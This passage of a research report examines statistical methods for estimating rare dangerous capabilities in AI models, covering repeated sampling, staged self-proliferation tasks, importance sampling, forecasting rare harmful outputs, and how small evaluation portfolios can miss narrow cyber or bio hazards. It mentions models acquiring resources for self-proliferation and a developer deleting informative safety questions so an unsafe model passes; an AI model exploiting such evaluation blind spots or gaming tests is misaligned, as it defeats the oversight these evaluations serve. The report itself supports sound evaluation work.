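They recommend a Bayesian calculation that combines the results with what the evaluator already knew, such as how an earlier model did. Choosing a supposedly neutral starting assumption still takes judgement. After ten failures in ten attempts, the average estimate of the success rate is 8.3% under one common choice and 4.5% under another.

### Failures with a shared cause

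These limits assume that attempts are independent. Suppose two models both have an average success rate of 2% across a large set of tasks. Model X has a 2% chance on every task, while model Y always succeeds on 2% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. If each model makes 25 attempts at one randomly chosen task, the probability that all 25 fail is 0.60 for X and 0.98 for Y, because Y fails every attempt at a task if it fails the first. If each model instead makes one attempt at each of 25 randomly chosen tasks, the probability is 0.60 for both.

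Real models are probably somewhere in between. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the variation between problems with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, here called r and s. The average success rate is r/(r + s), and the correlation between two attempts at the same problem is 1/(r + s + 1). The chance that n attempts at one problem all fail is the product

s/(r + s) × (s + 1)/(r + s + 1) × … × (s + n − 1)/(r + s + n − 1)

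Each term is closer to 1 than the one before, because every failure makes it more likely that the model can't solve the problem at all. With r = 0.1 and s = 4.9, the average success rate is again 2% and the correlation is 0.17. The chance that all 25 attempts fail is then 0.83.

A shared cause also limits an attacker who has only one target, but not an attacker who can change targets. For the same r and s, 500 attempts at one randomly chosen task would succeed at least once only 38% of the time.

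Agents add another kind of dependence, because their memory and tools can carry the effects of one task into the next. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes agents from its formulas for this reason, since the formulas assume independent tasks.

### Repeating fewer tasks

If the only aim is to see at least one success, spreading attempts over many random tasks is at least as good as repeating a few. Repetition can still be better value when tasks are expensive to build and attempts are cheap. It also helps the evaluator find out where the successes come from. If a model succeeds once in single attempts at 100 tasks, it could have a 1% chance on every task, or be certain to succeed on one and have no chance on the rest. Only repeating the tasks can distinguish the two.

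To measure how much repetition can reveal, Angell and colleagues asked five openly released models 313 harmful questions, taking first one answer to each question and then 10,000 answers to each. The table shows the share of questions that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
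| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

This experiment measured whether models comply with harmful requests, not how capable they are. Another model graded the answers, and its mistakes matter more as the number of attempts grows. With 10,000 attempts per question, a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the questions. The low figure for Olmo suggests this grader made far fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers. Evaluators should still read any rare success before counting it.

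Repeating fewer tasks saves money, but the results are useful only if the chosen tasks resemble the ones attackers would try. Even small changes in wording can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the rewordings. Ten thousand failed attempts with the original wording would not have ruled out frequent success with the reworded question.

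### Credit for intermediate steps

An evaluator can learn more from a long task by splitting it into stages. They start the model from a prepared state at the beginning of each stage, measure how often it passes, and multiply the rates. If a model passes four stages 30%, 20%, 40% and 20% of the time, its chance of completing the task is 0.48%. Ten runs of each stage would give a rough estimate of that chance, while 40 attempts at the whole task would have an 82% chance of producing no successes.

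Phuong and colleagues (2024) used this method on tasks related to self-proliferation, which includes a model acquiring resources or setting up its own infrastructure. On one four-stage task, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs of every stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the success rate from such results. If a model had an 8.8% chance of passing each stage, it would have a 2.5% chance of failing all forty runs. Its chance of passing all four stages in a row would then be 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. An evaluator who counted only complete attempts would need about 61,000 failures to set a limit that low.

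The risk from repeated attempts depends on whether the model keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count each try at a single stage as one attempt. If every failure sends the model back to the start, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, the same record guarantees a chance below 1% for only ten attempts. A real intrusion may well be closer to the case where progress is kept, because an intruder who fails at one step may still control the computers already taken over.

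The saving also requires that no hidden cause affects several stages. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing each of two stages. It passes both 1% of the time if the results are independent, but 10% of the time if one lucky choice at the start determines both results. The prepared states must also be no harder than the ones a model would reach by itself, and there must be no route that skips a stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which estimates from stages were sometimes lower than the actual success rate on the whole task.

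A grader also has to judge whether the model passed each stage. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) notes that these judgements can depend on how the stages are defined and on the grader's biases. Its checklist lets the grader withhold a verdict when the record of a run contains too little evidence.

### Sampling where success is more likely

Another approach is to look for whatever makes the model succeed. But finding one case isn't the same as estimating how often such cases occur, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. Zhao (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, between tests that look for faults and tests that measure reliability under stated conditions of use. Importance sampling does some of both, since the evaluator makes more attempts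 where success seems likely, then gives each of those successes less weight.

Suppose a suite has 1,000 versions of a task, and a model can succeed only on the 20 that involve an outdated program, where it succeeds half the time. Its overall success rate is 1%, and 100 random attempts would all fail 37% of the time. An evaluator who suspects that the outdated program matters makes 50 attempts on those 20 versions and 50 on the rest. On average, 100 random attempts would include only two on those 20 versions, so the evaluator counts each success there as 2/50, or 1/25, of a success. With about 25 successes, the estimate is (25 × 1/25)/100, or 1%. Its standard error is about 0.14 percentage points, and random sampling would need about 5,000 attempts to be as precise. The evaluator should still test the other versions, because if the suspicion is wrong, half the attempts test the wrong versions.

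In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure rare failures, which involve the same arithmetic as rare successes. They turned nine school mathematics problems into templates and changed the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They tested three small models and counted a failure when the majority vote of several answers was wrong. Their program began with random versions, recorded which names and numbers appeared in the failures, and drew those more often in the next round. After ten rounds, it mixed in some random versions and reweighted the results.

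The method worked well when failures were concentrated. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b-low involved the fraction 2/7. In most cases, the method cut the number of draws needed by more than half compared with random sampling. The largest reduction was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with 16 answers per vote. With four answers per vote, the reduction on the same template was only about 1.1-fold, and on another template there was almost none even with 16. These figures come from the best of many settings that Kim and colleagues tried, so an evaluator who had to choose the settings in advance would probably get a smaller reduction.

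The extra precision revealed differences between models that looked equally good. On one template, gpt-oss-20b-low failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct 0.061%, although both were more than 99.9% accurate.

Evaluators may save less testing when they look for rare dangerous successes. A majority vote removes lucky answers, but one lucky answer may be all an attacker needs, and Kim and colleagues expect their method to work less well without voting. The method also needs some failures to learn from. For nine pairs of models and templates, Kim and colleagues found none in 100,000 versions and could only report an ordinary upper limit on the failure rate. An evaluator looking for rare successes has the same problem if the model never succeeds.

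Angell and colleagues found likely successes in a different way, by altering a model's internal activity so that it refused less often. They sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original was to produce it. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary counting and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, a reliable grader and an altered model that can produce every kind of harmful answer the original can. The experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason before answering. The method may do little to help estimate how often a model would succeed at a difficult network attack, because making a model less likely to refuse doesn't give it a skill it lacks.

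In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) work without an altered model. They repeatedly shift their sampling budget towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. The saving depends on recognising which partial answers are promising.

### Extrapolating from the highest success rates

An evaluator can also predict rare successes from small differences in how likely each query was to succeed, even when all of them failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a harmful output. They used the highest probabilities measured in a small set of queries to predict the highest in a much larger set.

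The main experiment covered 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues then calculated how likely two Claude models and their base versions were to respond with one particular harmful sentence. This calculation doesn't require sampling, so it can measure probabilities far too small to find by repeated attempts.

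To make a forecast, they took the ten highest probabilities and plotted −log(−log p) for each probability p against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that scored at least as high. The points lay roughly on a straight line, which they extended to rarer queries. Suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The natural logarithms of those probabilities are −9.2 and −6.9, so the logarithm shrinks by a quarter when the query is ten times rarer. If the line stays straight, the logarithm shrinks by another quarter with each further factor of ten, to −5.2 for 1 query in 10,000 (a probability of 0.6%) and −3.9 for 1 in 100,000 (2.1%).

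Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

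In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. Their estimates of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced a success, they had to sample 500 answers per query. An evaluator of agents would also have to sample repeatedly, at much greater cost, because no single sentence's probability would measure success at taking over a network.

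They also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful output when each query is answered once. This chance can be high even if no single query reliably produces harmful output, and it is closer to the risk from an attacker who tries many approaches. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones and that the line stays straight. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who learn from each refusal, who could find much more effective queries than the line predicts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead extrapolates over the number of attempts at each query, using a Beta distribution to model how success rates vary between queries. In that model, the share of queries that resist all N attempts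 eventually shrinks in proportion to N⁻ʳ. With r = 0.1, ten times as many attempts would still leave 79% of those queries unbroken. If the true distribution has a different shape near zero, the forecast can be badly wrong.

### An accurate average and a weak limit

A short test can match a model's average score on a full suite exactly and still provide little evidence about rare success. Suppose a model attempts each of a suite's 300 hard tasks once and fails them all. A test of ten tasks drawn at random from the suite would also give a score of zero. If the tasks are independent, the full suite limits the model's average success rate on such tasks to 1% with 95% confidence, while the short test limits it only to 26%.

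Item response theory can predict a model's success rate on hard items from its results on easier ones, but after a small test the prediction can be off by about a factor of three when success is rare. Suppose every item has a discrimination of a = 2, and an 11-item adaptive test has measured a model's ability with a standard error of 0.3. For a task 2.3 units harder than the estimated ability, the predicted success rate is 1%. If the true ability is two standard errors higher or lower, the rate is 3.2% or 0.3%. If the hard task's discrimination is actually 1.5, the prediction rises from 1% to 3.1% at the same ability, and the answers to the 11 items contain almost no information about which discrimination is right.

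A small test is most useful when the threshold requires fairly reliable success. Ten independent failures are good evidence against a 50% success rate, which would produce them only about once in 1,000 times, but they can't rule out a 1% rate, which would produce them about 90% of the time. Ruling out a 1% rate takes about 300 independent failures or one of the assumptions behind the more efficient methods. Showing that a model has an ability takes much less evidence. One genuine success in ten attempts puts the success rate above 0.5% with 95% confidence, and at that rate an attacker with 500 independent attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

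## Hazards that general capability does not predict

Repeating a task can reveal an ability only if the task requires it. Three hundred attempts at a biology problem will never show that a model can break into a network. The main objection to small portfolios is about this choice of tasks:

1. Selection methods choose the tests that best reproduce average scores, rankings or the variance that tests share.
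2. Some dangerous abilities appear only in the specific variance of one or two tests, the repeatable differences between models that the other tests don't explain.
3. Methods that aim at shared variance drop those tests.
4. A portfolio can therefore match the full suite's scores and still miss the hazard.

The conclusion follows if the three claims before it are true, and the hypothetical model B shows that it can happen in theory. Whether it happens in practice depends on how evaluators choose tests and how much real models differ in narrow ways. Some of the evidence below comes from tests of hacking and hazardous biology, but the broadest studies use general benchmarks.

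### What evaluators select for

BenchPress, metabench and most similar methods aim to reproduce scores or rankings, but developers don't choose their dangerous capability evaluations this way. They usually start from ways someone could cause harm and write tests of the abilities involved. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, counted ten biological evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Those numbers probably depended on the developers' judgement and effort rather than on a formula.

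Government testers have started using statistical shortcuts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines each model's cyber results into one number using item response theory. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists a score of 32% for another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a set of difficult hacking challenges, which CAISI estimated after running only some of the challenges on that model.

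CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had even less evidence about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because the way they could access it limited which tests they could run. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) therefore bases its overall cyber estimate on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn each of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and was far behind the strongest US models. It never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

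The two institutes also ran The Last Ones, the simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest models. Both tests put the models in the same order, so ExploitBench alone would have been enough to rank them. But Kimi K3 took over the entire network in one of its ten attempts, and nobody could have inferred that from ExploitBench, where it had no complete success.

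This is not a narrow hazard, because Kimi K3 held the same place on both tests. It does show, with real tests of dangerous capability, that a test can reproduce a ranking and still leave out what a safety evaluator most needs to know. (The network has no active defenders and contains a deliberate route for the attacker, so a takeover there is easier than a real one.)

### Tasks that no earlier model has passed

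Before fitting an item response model, researchers usually remove every item that gave the same result for all the calibration models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of 5,255 items from refusal and truthfulness benchmarks, including some without a valid answer. They removed items with no variation because these contain no information about differences between the models in the study.

If every model fails an item, its difficulty also can't be estimated from the results alone. The harder the item is assumed to be, the better the data fit, so the best estimate is infinite. A researcher can prevent this by adding an assumption about which difficulties are plausible, but the estimate then depends more on that assumption than on the results.

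Both reasons justify leaving a task out when comparing old models, but not when testing new ones. Suppose a suite has 500 hacking tasks, including 40 that no calibration model has passed. The evaluator skips those 40 and counts them as failures. A new model passes 300 of the other 460 tasks and would also have passed ten of the 40. It would score 62% on the full suite, and the estimate is 60%, an error that most evaluators would accept. But the ten successes left out of the estimate are probably the best evidence in the suite that the new model is more dangerous than its predecessors.

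Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, is a real task of this kind. No model had solved it before GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted route, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses. An evaluator who chose a portfolio using only models that had failed Zero Energy would have seen no variation in its results, and so would have had no statistical reason to keep it.

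Entropy-based rules partly answer the objection, because they can keep an unusual test if the calibration models differ on it, as they did on the odd test in the invented suite of twenty. But a task that every calibration model fails has an entropy of zero, so these rules can't protect a test of an ability that none of those models has yet.

Some of these tasks are impossible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities that a model must use to run its own code on the target. Its designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the vulnerabilities can be exploited this way. Before keeping an unsolved task as a warning sign, an evaluator should check that a human expert can solve it.

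### Evidence that hazardous knowledge follows general capability

Choosing evaluations for their shared variance would be much safer if dangerous abilities rose and fell with general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether they do for an earlier generation of models. They collected the scores of 24 base models and 22 chat models on 14 general benchmarks and used the first principal component as a capability score. This component explained 72% of the variance in scores among the base models and 71% among the chat models.

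They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each of many safety benchmarks. A positive number means that more capable models got safer results. These are some of the figures for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgements | 0.80 |
| SafetyBench | Multiple-choice safety questions | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | 0.29 |
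| HarmBench, direct requests | Refusing harmful requests | 0.08 |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | −0.86 |

WMDP is the only test in the table that measures a dangerous capability, and it has the strongest correlation with general capability. More capable models correctly answered more of its questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. But general capability barely predicted whether a chat model would refuse a direct harmful request.

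Ai2's BenchMIRT analysis from September 2026 also places WMDP much closer to general reasoning than to safety. BBQ correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi, and a model can get it wrong by losing track of who did what. An evaluator who adds BBQ or WMDP to a portfolio to cover safety may mostly be adding another reasoning test.

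Ai2 warns that the two dimensions depend on which benchmarks the analysis included, and that a different mix could reveal other dimensions. It also points out that someone could misuse such an analysis. A developer could use the estimates to find the most informative safety questions and delete them, producing a test that an unsafe model could pass.

A SecureBio researcher said in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that trends in other fields also seemed to be appearing in biology. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that virology is a science like any other, so we should expect models that reach PhD level in other fields to reach it in virology too.

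This evidence makes it unlikely that most models are much better at hazardous biology than their general capability predicts. It is much weaker evidence about any single model, because a rank correlation can stay high even when one model's rank in hazardous biology is far from its rank in general capability, and that model could be the only one that needs extra safeguards.

### Textbook questions and laboratory troubleshooting

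Two tests of the same science can require different skills. Ho and Berg compared three of the biological tests that developers most often report: WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio designed. They judged VCT much more informative about real risk than the other two.

Many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz, perhaps because WMDP's designers wanted a tool for making models forget hazardous knowledge. One part of LAB-Bench tests whether a model can find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but someone planning an attack could look up the correct version. VCT focuses on working out why a virology experiment failed, often from an image. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that researchers pick up much of this knowledge in lab meetings and hallway conversations, not from textbooks. Expert virologists with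 internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities.

By June 2025, models scored near the maximum on WMDP and LAB-Bench but not on VCT. An evaluator who treated the three as interchangeable and kept only the cheapest could have ended up with a test that no longer separated the best models.

Ho and Berg, however, compared the content of the questions and did not analyze scores statistically, so they did not show that some models are much better at VCT than their general capability predicts. Testing this would require results from many models on several biological tests. Such results are scarce, so the score matrix has the most gaps in the area where specific variance would matter most. Ho and Berg note that outsiders rarely know how one developer's model would do on another developer's private test. Nobody could say, for example, how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's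 trial of help with acquiring a bioweapon.

Ho and Berg also argue that a low score on these benchmarks is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. This is reasonable if a model needs the textbook knowledge to help in a laboratory. If it could learn troubleshooting without that knowledge, a low WMDP score would be much less reassuring.

The full suite can also have blind spots. The biological evaluations that Ho and Berg reviewed barely covered access to equipment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users wrote in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. That was a failure of safeguards, not a new ability, but it illustrates the same problem. A selection method can only choose from tests that already exist, so even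 a portfolio that reproduces the full suite perfectly will miss whatever the suite omits.

### Cyber scores compared with general capability

The most direct way to look for a narrow ability is to compare a model's results in one field with its results overall. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) summarises general capability by fitting a two-parameter item response theory model to many benchmarks, treating each benchmark as an item. To score an AI model in a single field, Epoch AI keeps the benchmarks' properties fixed and re-estimates the AI model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

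A model's score in a particular field is usually close to its general score, at least in ordinary fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general score, 164, but led in software engineering with 167. An evaluator who looked only at the general scores would have picked the wrong model as the better programmer. Results on single benchmarks can differ more from general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports that their correlations with the general index range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, even though the index uses those benchmarks.

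Hacking is harder to study this way because the general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks. The cyber version, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, adds 34. Epoch AI also scales each field's index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The cyber index would therefore show a sudden jump by one model, but not a trend of all new models improving faster at hacking than at everything else.

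Claude Mythos Preview seems to have made such a jump. Epoch AI used about 15 cyber benchmarks to estimate that the model was seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The AI Security Institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models also substantially exceeded that trend.

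These charts compare the model with earlier cyber results, not with general capability, so a model seven months ahead in every field would look the same on both. The jump shows that cyber forecasts based on past trends can be too low, but it does not show that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than its other abilities would predict.

CAISI directly compared GLM-5.2's general and cyber capabilities. It found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but similar on cyber tests to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By the release dates of these comparable models, GLM-5.2's cyber capability was about two months ahead of its general capability. The kind of cyber test made at least as much difference, since AISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but only to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on long simulated attacks.

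CAISI's scores for four models also show how much depends on which general test an evaluator keeps:

| Model | GPQA Diamond | PortBench | CTF-Archive | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 91.4 | 41.7 | 39.3 | 21.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5 | 78.0 | 70.5 | 40.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9 | 80.1 | 65.6 | 57.2 |

GPQA Diamond was the first benchmark BenchPress picked. These models' scores on it span less than five points, with standard errors of around two, while their ExploitBench scores run from 21 to 57. The correlation between the two tests is only 0.36. But GPQA Diamond has become so easy that it no longer separates these models, which means the low correlation isn't good evidence that hacking is a separate ability.

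ExploitBench scores correlate more strongly with PortBench (0.90), in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, than with CTF-Archive (0.78), the other cyber test. Four models are far too few for a firm conclusion, but on these figures an ordinary programming test that is still hard enough would have predicted the exploit scores quite well.

Smaller models occasionally do better than their general capability suggests. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, found that o4-mini slightly outperformed the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on hacking tasks. This is weak evidence, because the lead was small and Peters estimated how long the tasks would take a human expert instead of timing anyone.

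On the whole, the measured departures from what general capability predicts amount to months rather than years of progress for general-purpose models. General capability is a decent guide to a model's hacking ability, but it may still mispredict whether a model crosses a threshold, because a few months can separate a model that never solves a network from one that always does. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra solved it every time, although Sol's general score of 162 was only four points lower. GPT-6 Astra may have gained a particular skill, or a small general improvement may have been enough to get it past the hardest step.

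### Specialist models

General scores are least useful for highly specialised models, which may score low on Epoch AI's general index despite being very capable in their own field. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human but could do nothing else.

Biological design tools are the most worrying case. Programs such as AlphaFold 3 and ESM3 work with proteins and other molecules, and Ho and Berg mention the argument that these tools could increase the worst possible harm more than language models could, by helping someone design a pathogen. They can't answer general science questions or fix software, so they have no general capability score from which to predict the hazard, and evaluators have to test them directly on biological design.

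The same concern applies to a language model that can operate such a tool. Its scores without the tool could be ordinary, and a portfolio calibrated on models without the tool could not predict what the model and tool can do together.

### Whether severe harm needs broad competence

A defender of small portfolios could argue that narrow abilities exist but are not dangerous on their own. To attack a computer system, for example, someone has to find a weakness, build an exploit for it, plan the attack, and recover from mistakes. A model that is good at only one of these things may not get far, and a model that is good at all of them will probably score well on general tests.

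General capability is a useful guide to the hazard from a weak model acting alone. Suppose an attack has three stages, and a model has a 10% chance of planning it, a 10% chance of finding a flaw and a 50% chance of building the exploit. The model completes the whole attack only 0.5% of the time, even though it is much better at building exploits than at the other two stages.

General capability does not reliably predict whether a strong model can complete a multi-stage attack. Suppose an attack requires three stages, and a model has a 90% chance of completing each of the first two but only a 2% chance of completing the third, building the exploit. The attack succeeds 1.6% of the time. Perfecting the first two stages would raise this only to 2%, while raising the exploit stage to 50% would raise it to about 40%. Once a model is broadly competent, a narrow improvement in its weakest stage can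 account for most of the increase in its success rate, yet might barely change its scores on general tests.

Mythos Preview may be an example. Epoch AI found a clear advance in building exploits but was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, tried the model, and it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. An evaluator who kept only a test of finding flaws might have seen little change.

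Users can also supply skills that a model lacks. An experienced criminal who can already plan an attack and find a flaw needs help only with the exploit, which raises the weak model's success rate from 0.5% to 50%. The need for broad competence therefore provides less protection against skilled users.

### Whether the leftover differences are noise

The part of a score that general capability doesn't explain may also be random error. A correlation of 0.86 between WMDP and general capability leaves about 26% of the variance in the models' ranks unexplained. If all of that were error, dropping WMDP would lose no information.

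Chance in the selection of test questions can't account for much of the variation in scores that general capability doesn't predict. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, so a model that answers 70% of them correctly has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, this error makes up less than 2% of the variance in scores. Most of the remaining unpredicted variation would probably recur if an evaluator repeated the test.

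When some models score higher than their general capability predicts, that doesn't necessarily mean they have more dangerous knowledge, since models also differ in how often they refuse and how well they handle multiple-choice questions. An evaluator could ask the same questions in an open-ended format, with refusals switched off. If the same models still scored higher than predicted, the difference would probably come from real knowledge.

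Luck is also an unlikely explanation for Mythos Preview's estimated seven-month lead, which puts it nearly three standard errors above the trend, judging from the lower end of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI looked closely at this model because people already thought it was exceptional, so it should be compared with the luckiest of many ordinary models. The luckiest of 20 would typically be only about two standard errors above the trend.

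### How much benchmark scores leave open

Even perfectly precise benchmark scores don't fully determine what a model can do. Two models can have identical scores and still differ greatly in an ability that none of the benchmarks measures.

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, tries to calculate how large such hidden differences could be. The paper treats each model's abilities as a convex shape, meaning one without dents, and limits the hidden difference between two shapes in the directions that the benchmarks cover to

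ε + CR / m^(1/(d − 1))

Here m is the number of benchmarks, d is their effective dimensionality, R is the size of the region that contains the models, ε is a measurement error, and C is a factor that depends mainly on d. If d is 5, halving the second term takes about 16 times as many benchmarks, because m is then raised to the power of only 1/4.

The calculated values are not informative, though. For 12 general benchmarks and the 148 best models in the sample, Wang gives an upper limit of 27.6 units on the hidden difference. The region's radius, R, is 7.3, so no two shapes inside it can be more than 14.6 units apart. The limit therefore rules out nothing, and it doesn't show that real models have hidden differences close to that size.

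In a more useful experiment, Wang repeatedly split the 12 benchmarks at random into a visible half and a hidden half. In 92% of 500 trials, the best model on the visible half was not the best on the hidden half, and on average 2.83 of the top five models changed. However, the leading models were nearly tied, so small differences could reorder them, and none of the benchmarks tested dangerous capabilities. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that coming first on one set of tests is poor evidence of coming first on another.

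### Faults missed by smaller software test suites

Software engineers have tested a similar argument more directly. Large programs come with thousands of tests, and running them all after every change is expensive. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set that runs all the same parts of the program, which is called test suite minimisation. Researchers can put known faults into a program and count how many the smaller set misses.

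*Effect of Test Set Minimization on Fault Detection Effectiveness* (Wong, Horgan and colleagues, 1995) found that smaller test sets for common Unix programs detected nearly as many faults as the originals. But *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Minimization on the Fault Detection Capabilities of Test Suites* (Rothermel, Harrold and colleagues, 1998) found that, for a different group of programs, minimisation could severely reduce the number of faults detected.

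For example, suppose a program divides by x − y. One test uses x = 5 and y = 3, and another uses x = 4 and y = 4. Both run the same lines, so a minimiser treats one of them as redundant. But only the second test makes the program divide by zero and crash, so removing it would leave the fault undetected.

Minimisation can look nearly harmless in a study where most faults are easy to detect, and very harmful in one where most are hard. Suppose an engineer cuts 100 tests to ten without regard to which ones reveal the fault. If each test has a 25% chance of revealing it, the ten tests will detect it 94% of the time. If each has only a 1% chance, the full set will detect it 63% of the time and the ten tests 10%.

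Studies of shortened AI tests have mostly measured how well they reproduce scores and rankings, rather than whether they miss narrow hazards. This is like checking how much of a program a reduced set of software tests runs, without counting the missed faults that only a few tests reveal.

Evaluators could use past models to run the missing experiment, which would test whether a small portfolio catches dangerous models. They would choose the portfolio using only models released before a certain date, then count how many of the later models that crossed a capability threshold on the full suite it would have flagged. To include narrow hazards, they could add models fine-tuned for one dangerous skill, much as software researchers plant faults in programs to check whether their tests find them. The experiment would need detailed results from many models on the same dangerous capability evaluations,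 and developers keep most of those results private.

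## Setting the budget and testing in stages

Until someone runs that experiment, evaluators have to set a budget without knowing how much a small portfolio misses. They can start by asking which decisions each test could change. A bad result might lead a developer to hold a model back, restrict who can use it or add safeguards. If the developer would do the same thing whatever the score, the test can't prevent harm, although researchers may still learn something.

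Decision theorists call this the value of information, which is the expected loss from deciding without the result minus the expected loss from deciding with it. A test is worth running if this value exceeds its cost. Most of the figures below are hypothetical. The accounts of developers' practice come from their own policies, which describe what the developers intend to do and contain little evidence of how well it works.

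### What one test is worth

In this invented example, there is a 5% chance that a new model has a narrow hazard. If the developer doesn't notice, the hazard will cause $50 million of harm that safeguards would have prevented. A direct test costs $200,000 and detects the hazard 80% of the time. The expected benefit is

0.05 × 0.80 × $50 million = $2 million

or ten times the price. The test would still pay for itself if the chance of the hazard were only 0.5%, because 0.005 × 0.80 × $50 million is $200,000.

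Whether the test is worth its price depends on whose losses count. If the developer would bear only 5% of the harm, its own expected benefit from the test would be $100,000, half the test's price. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore skip a test that is well worth running for society as a whole.

The test may also raise false alarms. Suppose it flags 10% of models that don't have the hazard, and each false alarm costs $3 million in delays, unneeded safeguards and lost sales. The expected cost of false alarms is 0.95 × 0.10 × $3 million, or $285,000. The test is then worth about $1.5 million after subtracting its price, and the break-even chance rises from 0.5% to about 1.2%.

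There is also an upper threshold for the hazard's probability, above which the developer should add safeguards without waiting for a test. With these figures, the threshold is about 5.7%, where the expected harm from releasing the model without safeguards equals the expected waste from adding them to a safe model. Above that point, the test is useful only because it can clear safe models for release without safeguards.

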